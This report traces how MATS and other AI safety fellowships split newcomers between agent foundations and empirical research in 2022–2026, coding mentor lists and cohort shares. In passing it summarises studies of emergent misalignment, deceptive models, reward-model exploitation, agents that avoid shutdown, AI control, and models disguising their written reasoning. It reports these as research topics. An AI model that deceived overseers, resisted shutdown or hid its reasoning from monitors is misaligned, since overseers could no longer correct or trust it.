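# How AI safety training programs divided new researchers between agent foundations and empirical work, 2022–2026

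## What is a research stream, and how does agent foundations differ from the study of model behavior?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical branch studies what these systems do, why they do it, and how to make them do what people intend. Most newcomers now enter through a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an established researcher. Some study agent foundations, the mathematics and philosophy of what agents, goals and trust are, in the hope of finding results that hold for any capable system. Others run experiments on language models that companies have already trained. How newcomers divide between the two depends heavily on how the fellowships work.

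### Inside a mentor-led fellowship

Of the fellowships, MATS, a nonprofit program in Berkeley and London, has the fullest public record. Its initials stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars until at least November 2025, when a member of its operations staff used that name in a call for applicants (Ha, 2025). They now stand for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. By August 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni.

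MATS's *Frequently asked questions* defines a track as a broad research area, such as Empirical or Theory, and a stream as a research agenda with one or more mentors who guide fellows through related projects. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, applicants first submitted a general application. Those who passed that stage on the Empirical track then took tests of research taste and coding, while those on the other tracks went straight to choosing streams. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. Applicants also ranked streams, and a matching process produced the offers. MATS compares the whole procedure to applying to PhD supervisors.

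MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* analyzes the summer 2026 round, in which about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places. Of the 108 who accepted an offer, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. The analysis also gives the formula used to screen Empirical applicants. Research skills made up half the score and technical execution 35 percent. Mathematics accounted for a fifth of technical execution, or 7 percent of the total score.

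The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows receive $1,600 a week, housing and a computing budget, and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They usually write a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can then win a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about three quarters of fellows do. MATS (2026) estimates that extensions make up about 60 percent of the time fellows spend in the program, so the stream a fellow chooses in the spring can determine their research for more than a year. Afterwards, fellows look for a job, start a PhD, work independently or found something of their own. By MATS's count, 75 percent of those who finished before 2026 now work in the field.

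If no mentor on the list covers a subject, almost nobody in the program can study it during those months. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29* said that applicants for the Winter 2026 cohort would not be considered unless they applied to at least one specific stream. Mentors also limit how many people they take. The stream of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, tried out about 32 people online in early 2026 for about 8 places in the summer.

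How much freedom fellows have to choose a project varies by stream. The mentors of one MATS stream, on cybersecurity benchmarks, say they will assign the project direction. The "megastream" is a group of mentors who share one application. In the opening week, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows choose among them or pitch their own. Lee Sharkey, who works on breaking neural networks into parts, refuses to assign directions because he thinks people do good research only on what already interests them. He still wants projects to draw on SPD, a method for splitting a network's parameters into meaningful pieces.

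Researchers can change direction after a stream. Jesse Hoogland was a fellow in Evan Hubinger's stream on deceptive AI in the winter of 2022–23. According to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, he grew interested during that time in how AI systems develop in training, and he now runs Timaeus, an organization built around a different body of theory. The mentor list is therefore good evidence of what people worked on during a cohort, but weaker evidence of what they did next.

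### Agent foundations: when can an agent trust its successor?

An AI system might be able to rewrite its own code or build a more capable successor. Its designers would need to know whether a safety property they gave it, such as avoiding catastrophic harm to people, would survive the change. Researchers call this the tiling problem, because the property has to repeat from one version to the next as a tile repeats across a floor. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) describes a harder form, in which the successor is far more intelligent than its predecessor and must serve the predecessor's goals in situations the predecessor cannot understand.

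Early work considered agents that act only on what they can prove, and it ran into Löb's theorem. Roughly, a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An agent that reasons within such a system therefore cannot certify, in general, that whatever it proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that to approve a successor, the agent would have to vouch for every judgment the successor might make, when it cannot vouch even for its own current reasoning.

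*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead considers agents that weigh probabilities, for which Löb's theorem poses no such obstacle. It says that one agent trusts another, relative to a stated set of possible modifications, when the first does not prefer to modify the second given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times. With this definition, researchers can try to prove or refute that one agent trusts another.

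Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would face. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent picks its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. They prove in a few lines that such an agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. For any policy π with self-modification, there is an effective policy, eff(π), with the same outward behavior and no self-modification. The proof assumes that utility depends only on outward behavior, so π and eff(π) have the same expected utility and π cannot be strictly better.

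The authors call this unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later self to trust. In the older UDT 1.0, the agent chooses one action at a time and has to rely on choices it cannot foresee. A counterexample shows that such an agent can have a reason to rewrite itself. The agent must twice press either a green or a red button, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it starts out believing that its other press will probably be red, it presses red and can end up with the smaller prize.

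So the theorem needs an assumption that rules out such traps. Demski and colleagues give a version with five assumptions, under which UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action, but they criticize one of the five. It requires the agent to know how good its future choice will be without knowing what the choice is, like a chess player who knows the value of the next move before finding it. They describe the results as mathematical sketches, far from practical advice.

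Agent foundations research also includes negative results. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if proposed modifications can refer to the check that evaluates them, no computable check can both always give an answer and approve all the good modifications and only those. This holds even when the measure of "good" is perfectly specified. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself, and builds two that avoid the problem.

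A result in agent foundations is a definition that makes a question precise, a theorem with its assumptions stated, or a counterexample that refutes a plausible proposal. None of these requires running a model. Colleagues can check a proof line by line, but they also have to judge whether its assumptions resemble any real system, which is usually harder. So Demski, who mentors at MATS, rates an applicant's fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he has stopped trying to perfect decision theory in order to model something closer to what happens in AI companies. He models two idealized learners, one representing human scientific progress and the other AI progress, and studies the conditions under which one should trust the other.

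### Model behavior research: does bad training spread?

Model behavior research starts with an existing system. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on a small set of programming answers with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and widened the test in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had a model write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each kind of answer, then gave every copy 44 prompts. Most of the prompts were far from the field the copy had trained on, such as one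 asking what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded the replies, and the researchers read samples to check its grading. A reply counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

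Control copies trained on correct advice in the same fields did not turn malicious, so fine-tuning alone is not the cause. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training misbehaved to a similar degree, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to the loss of safety training.

In the study of model behavior, a result is a reproducible measured difference between a treated model and a control. Unlike a theorem, it depends on the prompts, the grader and the data. For example, when Wang and colleagues trained on natural human-written text instead of synthetic answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The finding may also fail to hold for the next model. A tiling theorem would cover that model if the model met its assumptions, but nobody can yet show that any real model does.

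The two kinds of work also suit different people. Applicants to one MATS stream on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are untrustworthy, are expected to have solid Python skills. Arthur Conmy, who mentors on interpretability, puts great weight on carrying out projects quickly.

### The work in between

Much of the field, including interpretability, fits neither description. Interpretability researchers look inside a network to explain or predict what it does, and they often begin from a behavioral finding. For example, in the second half of their paper, Wang and colleagues traced emergent misalignment to features of the network's internal activity that correspond to unsavory characters. Researchers in Nanda's stream choose their tools case by case, and sometimes just read the reasoning a model writes out. Sharkey's stream, also on interpretability, is in MATS's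 Theory track.

Hoogland (2025), in *SLT for AI Safety*, describes singular learning theory as a theory of Bayesian statistics in which the key to deep learning is the geometry of the loss function, which measures a network's error. Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behavior, and the theory makes predictions from the number and arrangement of these settings. For example, it predicts that learning can favor a simpler, less accurate solution over a complex, accurate one. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most alignment methods work by choosing training data, so their users need to know how data shapes a network's structure and how structure shapes behavior in new situations. The stream that Hoogland runs with Daniel Murfet takes fellows for both empirical and mathematical work. MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* gives examples of each: experiments on making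 models unlearn things, and proofs that a sampling method converges. Shallow Review's catalog entry *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* groups such work with attempts to catch dangerous capabilities as they form in training.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, wants to calculate what a neural network will do without running it, because random testing can miss rare disasters. Suppose a catastrophic output requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to estimate the combined probability. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results, using about three million trials in all. An algorithm would use the explanation of this structure, which might be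 as large and unreadable as the network itself, so ARC does not expect people to understand it.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for simple networks with random weights. Their method tracks the statistical distribution of activity through the network layer by layer, starting with averages and correlations and adding finer corrections as needed. For a network of width n and an error of about ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². They prove that their method can take time proportional to n/ε² if depth stays fixed and ε is small enough. Because the theorem is about large n and guarantees nothing at any particular width, they also compared the methods on networks 256 units wide, where theirs in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for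 wide random MLPs* says that trained networks, the ones that matter, will be much harder. A London stream on the same problem, which MATS's *Stream overview* calls "theoretical in flavour", lists experience with machine learning experiments as optional.

Game theory for AI systems splits in a similar way. In 2014 Barasz and colleagues used the logic of provability to study when programs will cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Babashov and Gini (2026) built learning agents for the repeated version of that game, with five different ways of deciding whom to trust, some based on experience and some on other agents' reports. They treat trust as an estimate inside a program and test it by having the program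 play, whereas Demski treats trust as a relation between agents and tries to prove that it holds.

"Theory" and "empirical" are therefore poor categories. MATS describes the methods of its Theory track as "largely paper, pen, and proof". But in autumn 2026 the track included a stream that builds security benchmarks, one on the moral status of AI systems, and one on improving human collective reasoning that would usually call for people who can build software. ARC's fellows belong to the same track, and ARC's paper reports experiments at length.

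### Three claims in one

The complaint that training programs pulled newcomers away from theory contains three claims, and any of them could be true without the next.

One claim is that between 2022 and 2026 a smaller part of each cohort worked on agent foundations and a larger part on trained models. Whether this is true depends on which streams are counted and whether "smaller" refers to a share or a number of people. A strict count includes only streams on agent foundations, while a broad count adds other mainly mathematical or conceptual work, such as singular learning theory and ARC's research. If a program doubles in size and keeps the same six theorists, their share halves but their number stays the same.

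Another claim is that the programs caused the change through the mentors they invited and the tests they set. Applicants may instead have wanted to work on the models everyone was using, employers may have hired for empirical work, funders may have paid for it, or theorists may have stopped offering to mentor. A program that adds empirical streams because applicants ask for them is following a trend, even if its mentor list becomes mostly empirical as a result.

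The last is that the change harms the field's theoretical capacity, meaning its ability to pose, solve and check foundational problems and to teach others to do so. Percentages may mislead here because so few people are involved. In spring 2025 Demski took on four mentees through AI Safety Camp, a separate program. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his coauthors on the trust paper, as he reported in *Understanding Trust project update*. In a subject this small, one mentor who stops teaching could matter more than a large change in the makeup of a MATS cohort.

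## How can a list of mentors show which way new researchers are going?

MATS publishes the names of its mentors when it opens applications for a cohort, so anyone can sort the mentors by subject and compare them across years. The result depends on what they count and how they handle mentors whose subject is unclear. The Winter 2022 cohort is the best early test because it had 17 mentors, up from seven the summer before.

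### Mentors, fellows or papers?

The mentor list in a call for applications is easy to find and shows what applicants could choose, but they may have gone on to do something different. The call *SERI MATS Program—Winter 2022 Cohort* lists 17 mentors, including Richard Ngo. (SERI, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, was then one of the program's two parent organizations.) The cohort began with six weeks of online training, after which selected fellows went to Berkeley for two months of research. Ngo took no fellows past the training, and neither did Daniel Kokotajlo, a mentor who was not on the original list. Applicants could also propose their own project without a mentor, and a list of mentors leaves out those who did.

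Early lists can also omit important mentors. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of learning agents, joined the winter 2023–24 cohort at the last moment. A count based on the first announcement would have missed her, the program's clearest example of agent foundations work.

Counting only the mentors who took fellows deals with cases like Ngo's, but it gives every mentor equal weight. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda was one of 23 mentors (4 percent) but supervised 10 of the 63 fellows (16 percent). Interpretability's share of that cohort therefore depends on whether one counts mentors, fellows' research or talks. By one mentor's rough count, 8 of the 23 mentors (35 percent) worked on mechanistic interpretability, the part of the subject that tries to reverse-engineer networks. The program put interpretability as a whole at 44 percent of fellows' research, and 52 percent of the final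 talks featured it. The mentor figure is lower partly because it covers a narrower category and partly because Nanda supervised so many fellows.

Counting fellows is the natural way to see where newcomers went, provided the count starts after any trial period. Nanda took 30 people into online training that winter to find the 10. Even after that period, a mentor's subject is only a guide to what a fellow does. In August 2022, Thomas and Eli surveyed the field's research agendas in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Thomas wrote most of the survey during a MATS fellowship under John Wentworth, a theorist, so a count by stream would record the time spent on it as agent foundations.

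Finished projects show what people actually did, but a list of papers overrepresents experiments. On its page about the Winter 2022 cohort, MATS displays eight papers. Seven report experiments on trained models, such as a lie detector that works by asking a language model unrelated questions. The eighth is mainly mathematical and is about how to reward a forecaster for honesty when the forecast can change the outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, a solution can come arbitrarily close to achieving this, but the paper proves that no such solution exists for predictions with more than two outcomes. It has 11 of the eight papers' roughly 2,550 citations.

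None of the eight is on Kosoy's research agenda, although Kosoy had fellows that winter, so a count of papers would have shown no output from the stream. A year later, Kosoy linked to three examples of the fellows' work and said that the most impressive one was still unpublished. By then, one of the fellows had taken a long-term position on the same agenda.

The best measure is therefore the number of fellows in each stream during the research phase. MATS reports 58 fellows and 17 mentors for Winter 2022, an average of 3.4 fellows per mentor. That average is not enough to calculate theory's share of fellows from its share of mentors. If four theorists had taken one fellow each, theory would have had 7 percent of the cohort, and if they had taken five each, it would have had 34 percent. A mentor list is a substitute that shows more about what the program offered than about how many people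 accepted.

### The strict and broad rules

A stream passes the strict rule if it studies agents in general, mainly by proof or philosophical argument. MATS's page for applicants, *Agent Foundations*, describes the subject slightly more narrowly, as a search for "a robust mathematical description" of agents and for AI that is provably aligned. Kosoy, the only mentor on the page, asks for applicants who have proved difficult original theorems. The strict rule also admits philosophical work that has not yet produced theorems.

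The broad rule also includes technical streams on narrower subjects, such as deception in trained models, if they rely mainly on mathematics or conceptual argument. Thomas and Eli draw a similar line between conceptual research, which consists of thinking about how to align powerful AI, and applied research, which consists of experiments with AI systems. Streams on strategy and policy count toward neither total but stay in the denominator.

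Some work belongs in two categories. MATS appears to label at least one stream in its Winter 2026 list both Empirical and Theory. Counting such a stream twice makes the shares add up to more than 100 percent, so it is better to classify each stream or project by its main method, and to give the result both ways if that method is unclear. For example, one Winter 2022 paper counts as empirical because the researchers altered the internal activity of a maze-solving network, even though their aim of understanding the goals of AI systems is close to a question in agent foundations.

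Mentors also change subject, so a label that fits a mentor in one cohort may be wrong for another, and each mentor has to be classified again for every cohort. Alex Turner came to the Winter 2022 cohort from work on shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values. By 2025, Turner's fellows were testing ways to stop language models from exploiting loopholes in what their training rewards.

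### Coding the Winter 2022 list

By reputation, five of the 17 mentors (29 percent) belong on the strict list: Andrew Critch, Vivek Hebbar, Kosoy, Nate Soares and Wentworth. Checking each mentor's work at the time makes that figure less certain.

Thomas and Eli's survey is the most useful source for the check because it dates from just before the cohort. They spent about 75 hours on it and present it as their best guess, without endorsement from the researchers it describes. Thomas had inside knowledge of Wentworth's stream but knew most of the other work only as an outsider. The survey does not name Ngo, Hebbar or Rebecca Gorman, so the codes for these three are based on their collaborators and on what the program's staff later wrote.

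| Mentor | Main work in late 2022 | Strict | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematical theory of learning agents | Yes | Yes |
| John Wentworth | What kinds of agents selection produces | Yes | Yes |
| Nate Soares | Goal-directed reasoning | Yes | Yes |
| Vivek Hebbar | Goal-directed reasoning, with Soares | Yes | Yes |
| Jesse Clifton | Game theory for interacting AI systems | Doubtful | Yes |
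| Andrew Critch | A video game as a test environment for AI | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Evan Hubinger | How to rule out deception during training | No | Yes |
| Stuart Armstrong | How goals extend to new situations | No | Doubtful |
| Rebecca Gorman | The same, with Armstrong | No | Doubtful |
| Alex Turner | Shard theory | No | Doubtful |
| Quintin Pope | Shard theory | No | Doubtful |
| Victoria Krakovna | Alignment research at DeepMind | No | Doubtful |
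| Richard Ngo | AI strategy and governance | No | No |
| Beth Barnes | Tests of power-seeking by language models | No | No |
| Dan Hendrycks | Safety benchmarks and competitions | No | No |
| Owain Evans | Truthfulness of language models | No | No |
| Neel Nanda | Interpretability | No | No |

Kosoy and Wentworth clearly count as agent foundations mentors. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of probability for agents that can describe only parts of their world precisely. An agent inside the world cannot hold a complete model of it, since the model would have to include the agent itself. Wentworth starts from things that already exist, such as organisms, markets and trained networks, and asks which features selection tends to give them. Thomas and Eli describe Wentworth's approach as agent foundations from the opposite direction to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Researchers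 at MIRI, a Berkeley nonprofit, usually write down the properties they want and then look for mathematics that satisfies them.

Soares, who led MIRI, and Hebbar together ran a stream on "consequentialist cognition", or reasoning that picks actions for their results. Applicants had to attempt either a set of three problems or a single problem that asked them to solve alignment under relaxed assumptions. The stream's question is about agents in general, so both names count as agent foundations. But the program's staff later described Hebbar's work at MIRI as empirical agent foundations, so the stream's method is less clear than its question. If Soares and Hebbar count as one because they shared a stream, the four secure names out of 17 (24 percent) become three out of 16 (19 percent).

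Critch is the least clear case among the original five. Critch's earlier work on Löb's theorem and cooperation between programs would qualify as agent foundations. But in August 2022 Critch's new company, Encultured, announced an online multiplayer game in which an AI would have to take part without ruining the fun or taking over. Thomas and Eli class Encultured as mostly applied. Critch may have supervised something more theoretical than the company's product, so "doubtful" is a fairer label than "no".

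Clifton could be reclassified in the other direction. Clifton worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which did foundational research on game theory and decision theory, and decision theory is part of agent foundations. But the center aimed to prevent conflict among several powerful AI systems. After Clifton commented on the survey, Thomas and Eli added that the center also worked on coordination among systems built with methods like today's. If both Critch and Clifton are counted, the strict share is 35 percent.

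The broad count is much less stable. It includes Hubinger because Hubinger's work at the time was largely conceptual. The aim was to find a property that excludes deception and that developers could check throughout training. One candidate was myopia, in which a system optimizes only for its current step and so gains nothing from a deception that would benefit it only later. The strict list excludes Hubinger because the work was about models produced by training.

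Armstrong is harder to classify. Suppose every lion in a set of training images stands in a desert and every husky in snow. A classifier could learn to recognize either the animals or the backgrounds, and there is no way to tell from the images which is correct. Armstrong wanted an algorithm that produces all the interpretations that fit the data, so that a later step can choose a safe one. The problem applies to any system that learns goals from examples, but the work consisted largely of algorithms and image datasets. Gorman founded the company Aligned AI with Armstrong, and there is no separate evidence for classifying Gorman differently, so the decision about Armstrong determines how both are counted and changes the result by 12 percentage points.

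How to classify Turner and Pope depends on the period considered. Thomas and Eli rate shard theory as a mixture of conceptual and applied work, but Turner's coauthored papers from the cohort, on the maze network and on steering language models through their internal activity, are experimental. Krakovna's classification is also uncertain, because Thomas and Eli give DeepMind's alignment work the same mixed rating.

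That gives a strict count of four (24 percent), or six (35 percent) with the doubtful cases, and a broad count of six (35 percent), or twelve (71 percent) with them. A high starting figure makes any later decline look larger, so a claim that theory declined should hold even when measured from the low end. The strict range is narrow enough for a rough comparison with later cohorts, but the broad range is so wide that a coder could produce a decline or a rise by changing a few labels.

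### Why a share needs a headcount beside it

MATS grew from 31 fellows in summer 2022 to about 120 places in summer 2026. If a hypothetical program had the same cohort sizes but kept six theorists, their share of the cohort would fall from 19 percent to 5 percent. If the number of theorists doubled to 12, their share would still fall to 10 percent. The program would need 23 theorists to keep the share at 19 percent.

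The share of fellows in agent foundations shows how a program divided its places and what a typical fellow would hear about from others in the cohort. The headcount helps show whether enough people are learning the subject to continue it, but it would stay the same even if every new place went to empirical streams. A falling headcount would be stronger evidence than a falling share that people were leaving theory, but it would not show why.

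The starting year also matters, and the earliest cohorts are too small to be a firm baseline. Hubinger was the only mentor in MATS's initial trial, so the share of any subject was either zero or 100 percent. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the call for the following summer, lists six mentors: Alex Gray, Barnes, Hubinger, Wentworth, Leo Gao and Armstrong. Only Wentworth clearly meets the strict rule, for a share of 17 percent. Recoding Armstrong would double it to 33 percent. MATS now counts seven mentors for that summer, so the strict share was 29 percent if the seventh was a theorist and 14 percent if not. The next winter's 24 percent would be a fall from 29 percent but a rise from 14 percent.

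Winter 2022 is a better baseline because it had more than twice as many mentors and nearly twice as many fellows. Each mentor still accounts for 6 percentage points, so a difference of that size between two cohorts may mean only that one person was too busy to mentor that season.

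## How did the mix of streams at MATS change from 2022 to 2026?

Agent foundations lost most of its share of MATS mentors early. Four of the 17 mentors in winter 2022 clearly worked on it, then two of 15 in summer 2023 and one of 23 the following winter. No later cohort with a usable mentor list had more than two. Most of the places went to work on trained models, although the favored kind of work changed several times, and from 2024 some went to governance.

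### The cohorts in one table

The strict and broad counts below are ranges. The lower number includes only the clear cases, and the upper number adds the doubtful ones. The early counts are of mentors, but the counts for two later cohorts are of research posters, which show more directly what the fellows did. A dash means there is no full list to count or MATS gave no figure.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Strict | Broad | MATS's own categories |
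|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 1–2 of 6 named mentors | 2–3 of 6 | — |
| Winter 2022 | 58 | 17 | 4–6 of 17 mentors | 6–12 of 17 | — |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 2–3 of 15 mentors | 3–7 of 15 | Final projects: evaluations or demonstrations about 33%, mechanistic interpretability about 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 (or 20) | 1–3 of 23 mentors | 6–7 of 23 | Research: interpretability 44%, evaluations or demonstrations 18%, oversight and control 17% |
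| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | — | — | Planned research: interpretability 35%, evaluations or demonstrations 17%, oversight and control 27% |
| Winter 2025 | about 80 | about 40 | 0–1 of 34 named mentors | 1–2 of 34 | Mentors: oversight and control 10, evaluations 7, governance 6, agency 6, interpretability 5 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 2–3 of 63 posters | 5–6 of 63 | Posters, without security: oversight and control 21, evaluations 14, interpretability 11, agency 9, governance 8 |
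| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | 2–4 of 54 posters | 4–6 of 54 | Posters: interpretability 17, oversight and control 13, governance 8, agency 6, evaluations 6, security 4 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | — | — | — |
| Autumn 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |

The two mentor figures for winter 2023–24 both come from MATS. *Winter 2024* gives 20 mentors, 16 of them new. But MATS also named seven returning mentors, which together with the 16 new ones makes 23. MATS may have reached the lower figure by counting some shared streams once, or by leaving out mentors who took no participants.

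The headcounts are approximate too. According to *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 72 survey respondents made up 46 percent of the alumni of the first four cohorts, which implies 155 to 158 people. Subtracting the three cohorts in the table leaves six to nine for the initial trial, a plausible number for a program with one mentor. Later totals match the cohort sizes less well. In November 2024 MATS said it had supported 344 scholars, about 35 more than the cohorts add up to. The call *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* gives 446, an increase of only 102, although the two cohorts in between had about 178 fellows. MATS seems to have changed whom it counts, perhaps by leaving out people who did only the online training. These discrepancies would not change a cohort's shares by much.

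Counting mentors has a more serious problem, which is that it tends to understate theory's share of the recent cohorts. Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, the number of mentors grew about fourteenfold while the number of fellows grew fourfold, so the average fell from 4.4 fellows per mentor to 1.2. Large shared streams explain part of this drop. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, each project in the megastream has a primary mentor and may have co-mentors. A theorist who worked alone with four fellows would be 1 percent of that summer's mentors but have 3 percent of its fellows.

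### Agent foundations shrank while the program was still small

Wentworth and Hebbar returned in summer 2023, but Kosoy, Soares and Critch did not. Clifton returned too and is again a doubtful case. The strict share was therefore 13 to 20 percent, compared with 24 to 35 percent in Winter 2022.

The broad count for that summer is again much less certain. Clifton belongs in it, but Hubinger and Krakovna did both conceptual and experimental work. Two new mentors, Janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis, are also hard to classify. MATS supported work that summer on simulator theory, which treats a language model as a simulator of the characters and situations in its text, and on "cyborgism", the use of language models to extend a researcher's thinking. Both ideas began as conceptual arguments, but people who work on them also spend a lot of time trying things out on models.

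By winter 2023–24 Wentworth and Hebbar had left. Kosoy, who returned late, ran the only clear agent foundations stream. Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld, who both worked on cooperation between AI systems, were doubtful cases. The number of clear agent foundations mentors had fallen from four to one, while the full mentor list had grown from 17 to 23. Growth elsewhere in the program could explain a fall in agent foundations' share of mentors, but not this fall in their number.

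By contrast, six mentors clearly met the broad rule in both Winter 2022 and winter 2023–24. The later six were Kosoy, Clifton, Oesterheld, Murfet, Hoogland and David Dalrymple. Murfet and Hoogland brought singular learning theory to the program. Dalrymple, known as davidad, asked applicants for their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines continuous change, sudden jumps and chance. Less of the mathematical and conceptual work was about agents in general than in Winter 2022.

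In the discussion under *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Ryan Kidd, who now codirects MATS, called the winter group "our most empirical research dominated cohort". Some of its fellows still proved theorems. Ali Cataltepe, for example, worked with Kosoy on automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states. The time needed to learn such an environment can grow with the number of states, and a short description can produce exponentially many states. They defined a language for building automata from parts, so that complexity would depend on the description instead, and proved conditions under which the resulting machines run in polynomial time.

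Companies usually train a model by rewarding it according to a learned estimate of what people want and penalizing it for moving too far from the original model. In another result, Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas, working with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, proved that the value of this penalty depends on the errors in the estimate. If very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), relaxing the penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though they warned that future ones might not be. The next winter's mentor list puts Garriga-Alonso under interpretability, so counting mentors by stream would not capture this theoretical work.

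MATS also displays two partly or wholly formal papers co-written by Krakovna, who was not among the 23 mentors. Work on both probably began in summer 2023. In one, Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Krakovna asked whether an agent that accepts being shut down in one setting would also accept it in a slightly different one. They proved that it would in two classes of cases, but found natural cases in which an arbitrarily small change to the setting could produce an agent that never shuts down. Anyone who tests a system in one environment and uses it in another has this problem, whether or not the system is a language model.

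### Interpretability grew first, then oversight and governance

MATS shifted from theory toward experiments early in the period from 2022 to 2026. After that, it repeatedly changed which kinds of experiments it favored.

At least two mentors, Nanda and Sharkey (who was not on the original list), worked on interpretability in Winter 2022. In summer 2023, about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability, and a third involved evaluations of what models can do or demonstrations that they can do something dangerous. Half a year later, 37 percent of the final talks involved mechanistic interpretability, and interpretability as a whole made up 44 percent of fellows' research. Evaluations and demonstrations had fallen to 18 percent. The figures for projects, talks and research are not strictly comparable, but the difference in measures alone is unlikely to explain a change this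 large.

MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was taking up too much of the program. Its plan for summer 2024, which Kidd gave in the same discussion, cut interpretability to 35 percent of research and raised oversight and control from 17 to 27 percent. (Oversight means checking the work of AI systems, including ones more capable than the people in charge of them.) Because the cohort was also growing, the plan still implied an increase in interpretability fellows, from about 28 the winter before to about 32. Oversight and control would grow from about 11 fellows to about 24.

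Agent foundations was in neither of these categories. Interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control together made up 79 percent of research in winter 2023–24 and 79 percent of the plan for the following summer, so the increase in control came out of interpretability's share. The other 21 percent now had to include governance, which had four confirmed mentors that summer. If the plan worked as intended, theory had to compete with governance for places in this remainder, which would grow from about 13 fellows to about 19.

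There is no way to check who got them, because MATS has "Coming soon" where the summer 2024 streams should be. At least one fellow did formal work on agents. Jack Foxabbott and colleagues extended a kind of diagram used in game theory to represent agents that reason about one another's beliefs and intentions, even when they don't share starting assumptions. They proved that important kinds of equilibrium, or stable combinations of strategies, exist in the new framework.

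For Winter 2025, MATS again reported deliberately reducing interpretability, this time in favor of evaluations and of oversight and control. The mentor lists show the same decline. By one mentor's count, about 8 of 23 mentors (35 percent) worked on mechanistic interpretability in winter 2023–24 and 11 of 39 (28 percent) in summer 2024. For Winter 2025, MATS listed 34 mentors, with 5 (15 percent) under interpretability of any kind and 10 under oversight and control.

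Governance had become a substantial part of the program by Winter 2025. In Winter 2022, the program supported two governance mentors, Ngo and Kokotajlo, but neither took fellows past the training. In Winter 2025, six of the 34 mentors were in governance and strategy, and each of the next two cohorts presented eight governance posters. Many fellows who were not doing experiments on models were therefore working on governance rather than theory.

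The move away from interpretability did not last, at least by MATS's labels. Leaving security aside, interpretability rose from 17 percent of posters in Summer 2025 to 34 percent in Winter 2026, while oversight and control fell from 33 to 26 percent and evaluations from 22 to 12 percent. Some of this change may be relabeling. In Summer 2025, the oversight and control category included projects on whether models can control or disguise their written reasoning (MATS, 2025). In Winter 2026, the interpretability category included several projects on when such reasoning can be trusted, though others stayed under oversight (MATS, 2026). The boundary between the two categories is too unclear to show which subject gained, but both consist mostly of experiments on trained models.

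### "Agency" was a mixture

From Winter 2025 to Winter 2026, the category closest to agent foundations was called Agency. MATS introduced it by saying that models become more "agentic", or able to act on their own, as they grow, and that researchers need ways to study this. The category covered how to model optimal agents, how agents interact, and how to align some agents with others. Both theorists and researchers running experiments on chatbots could work on any of these questions.

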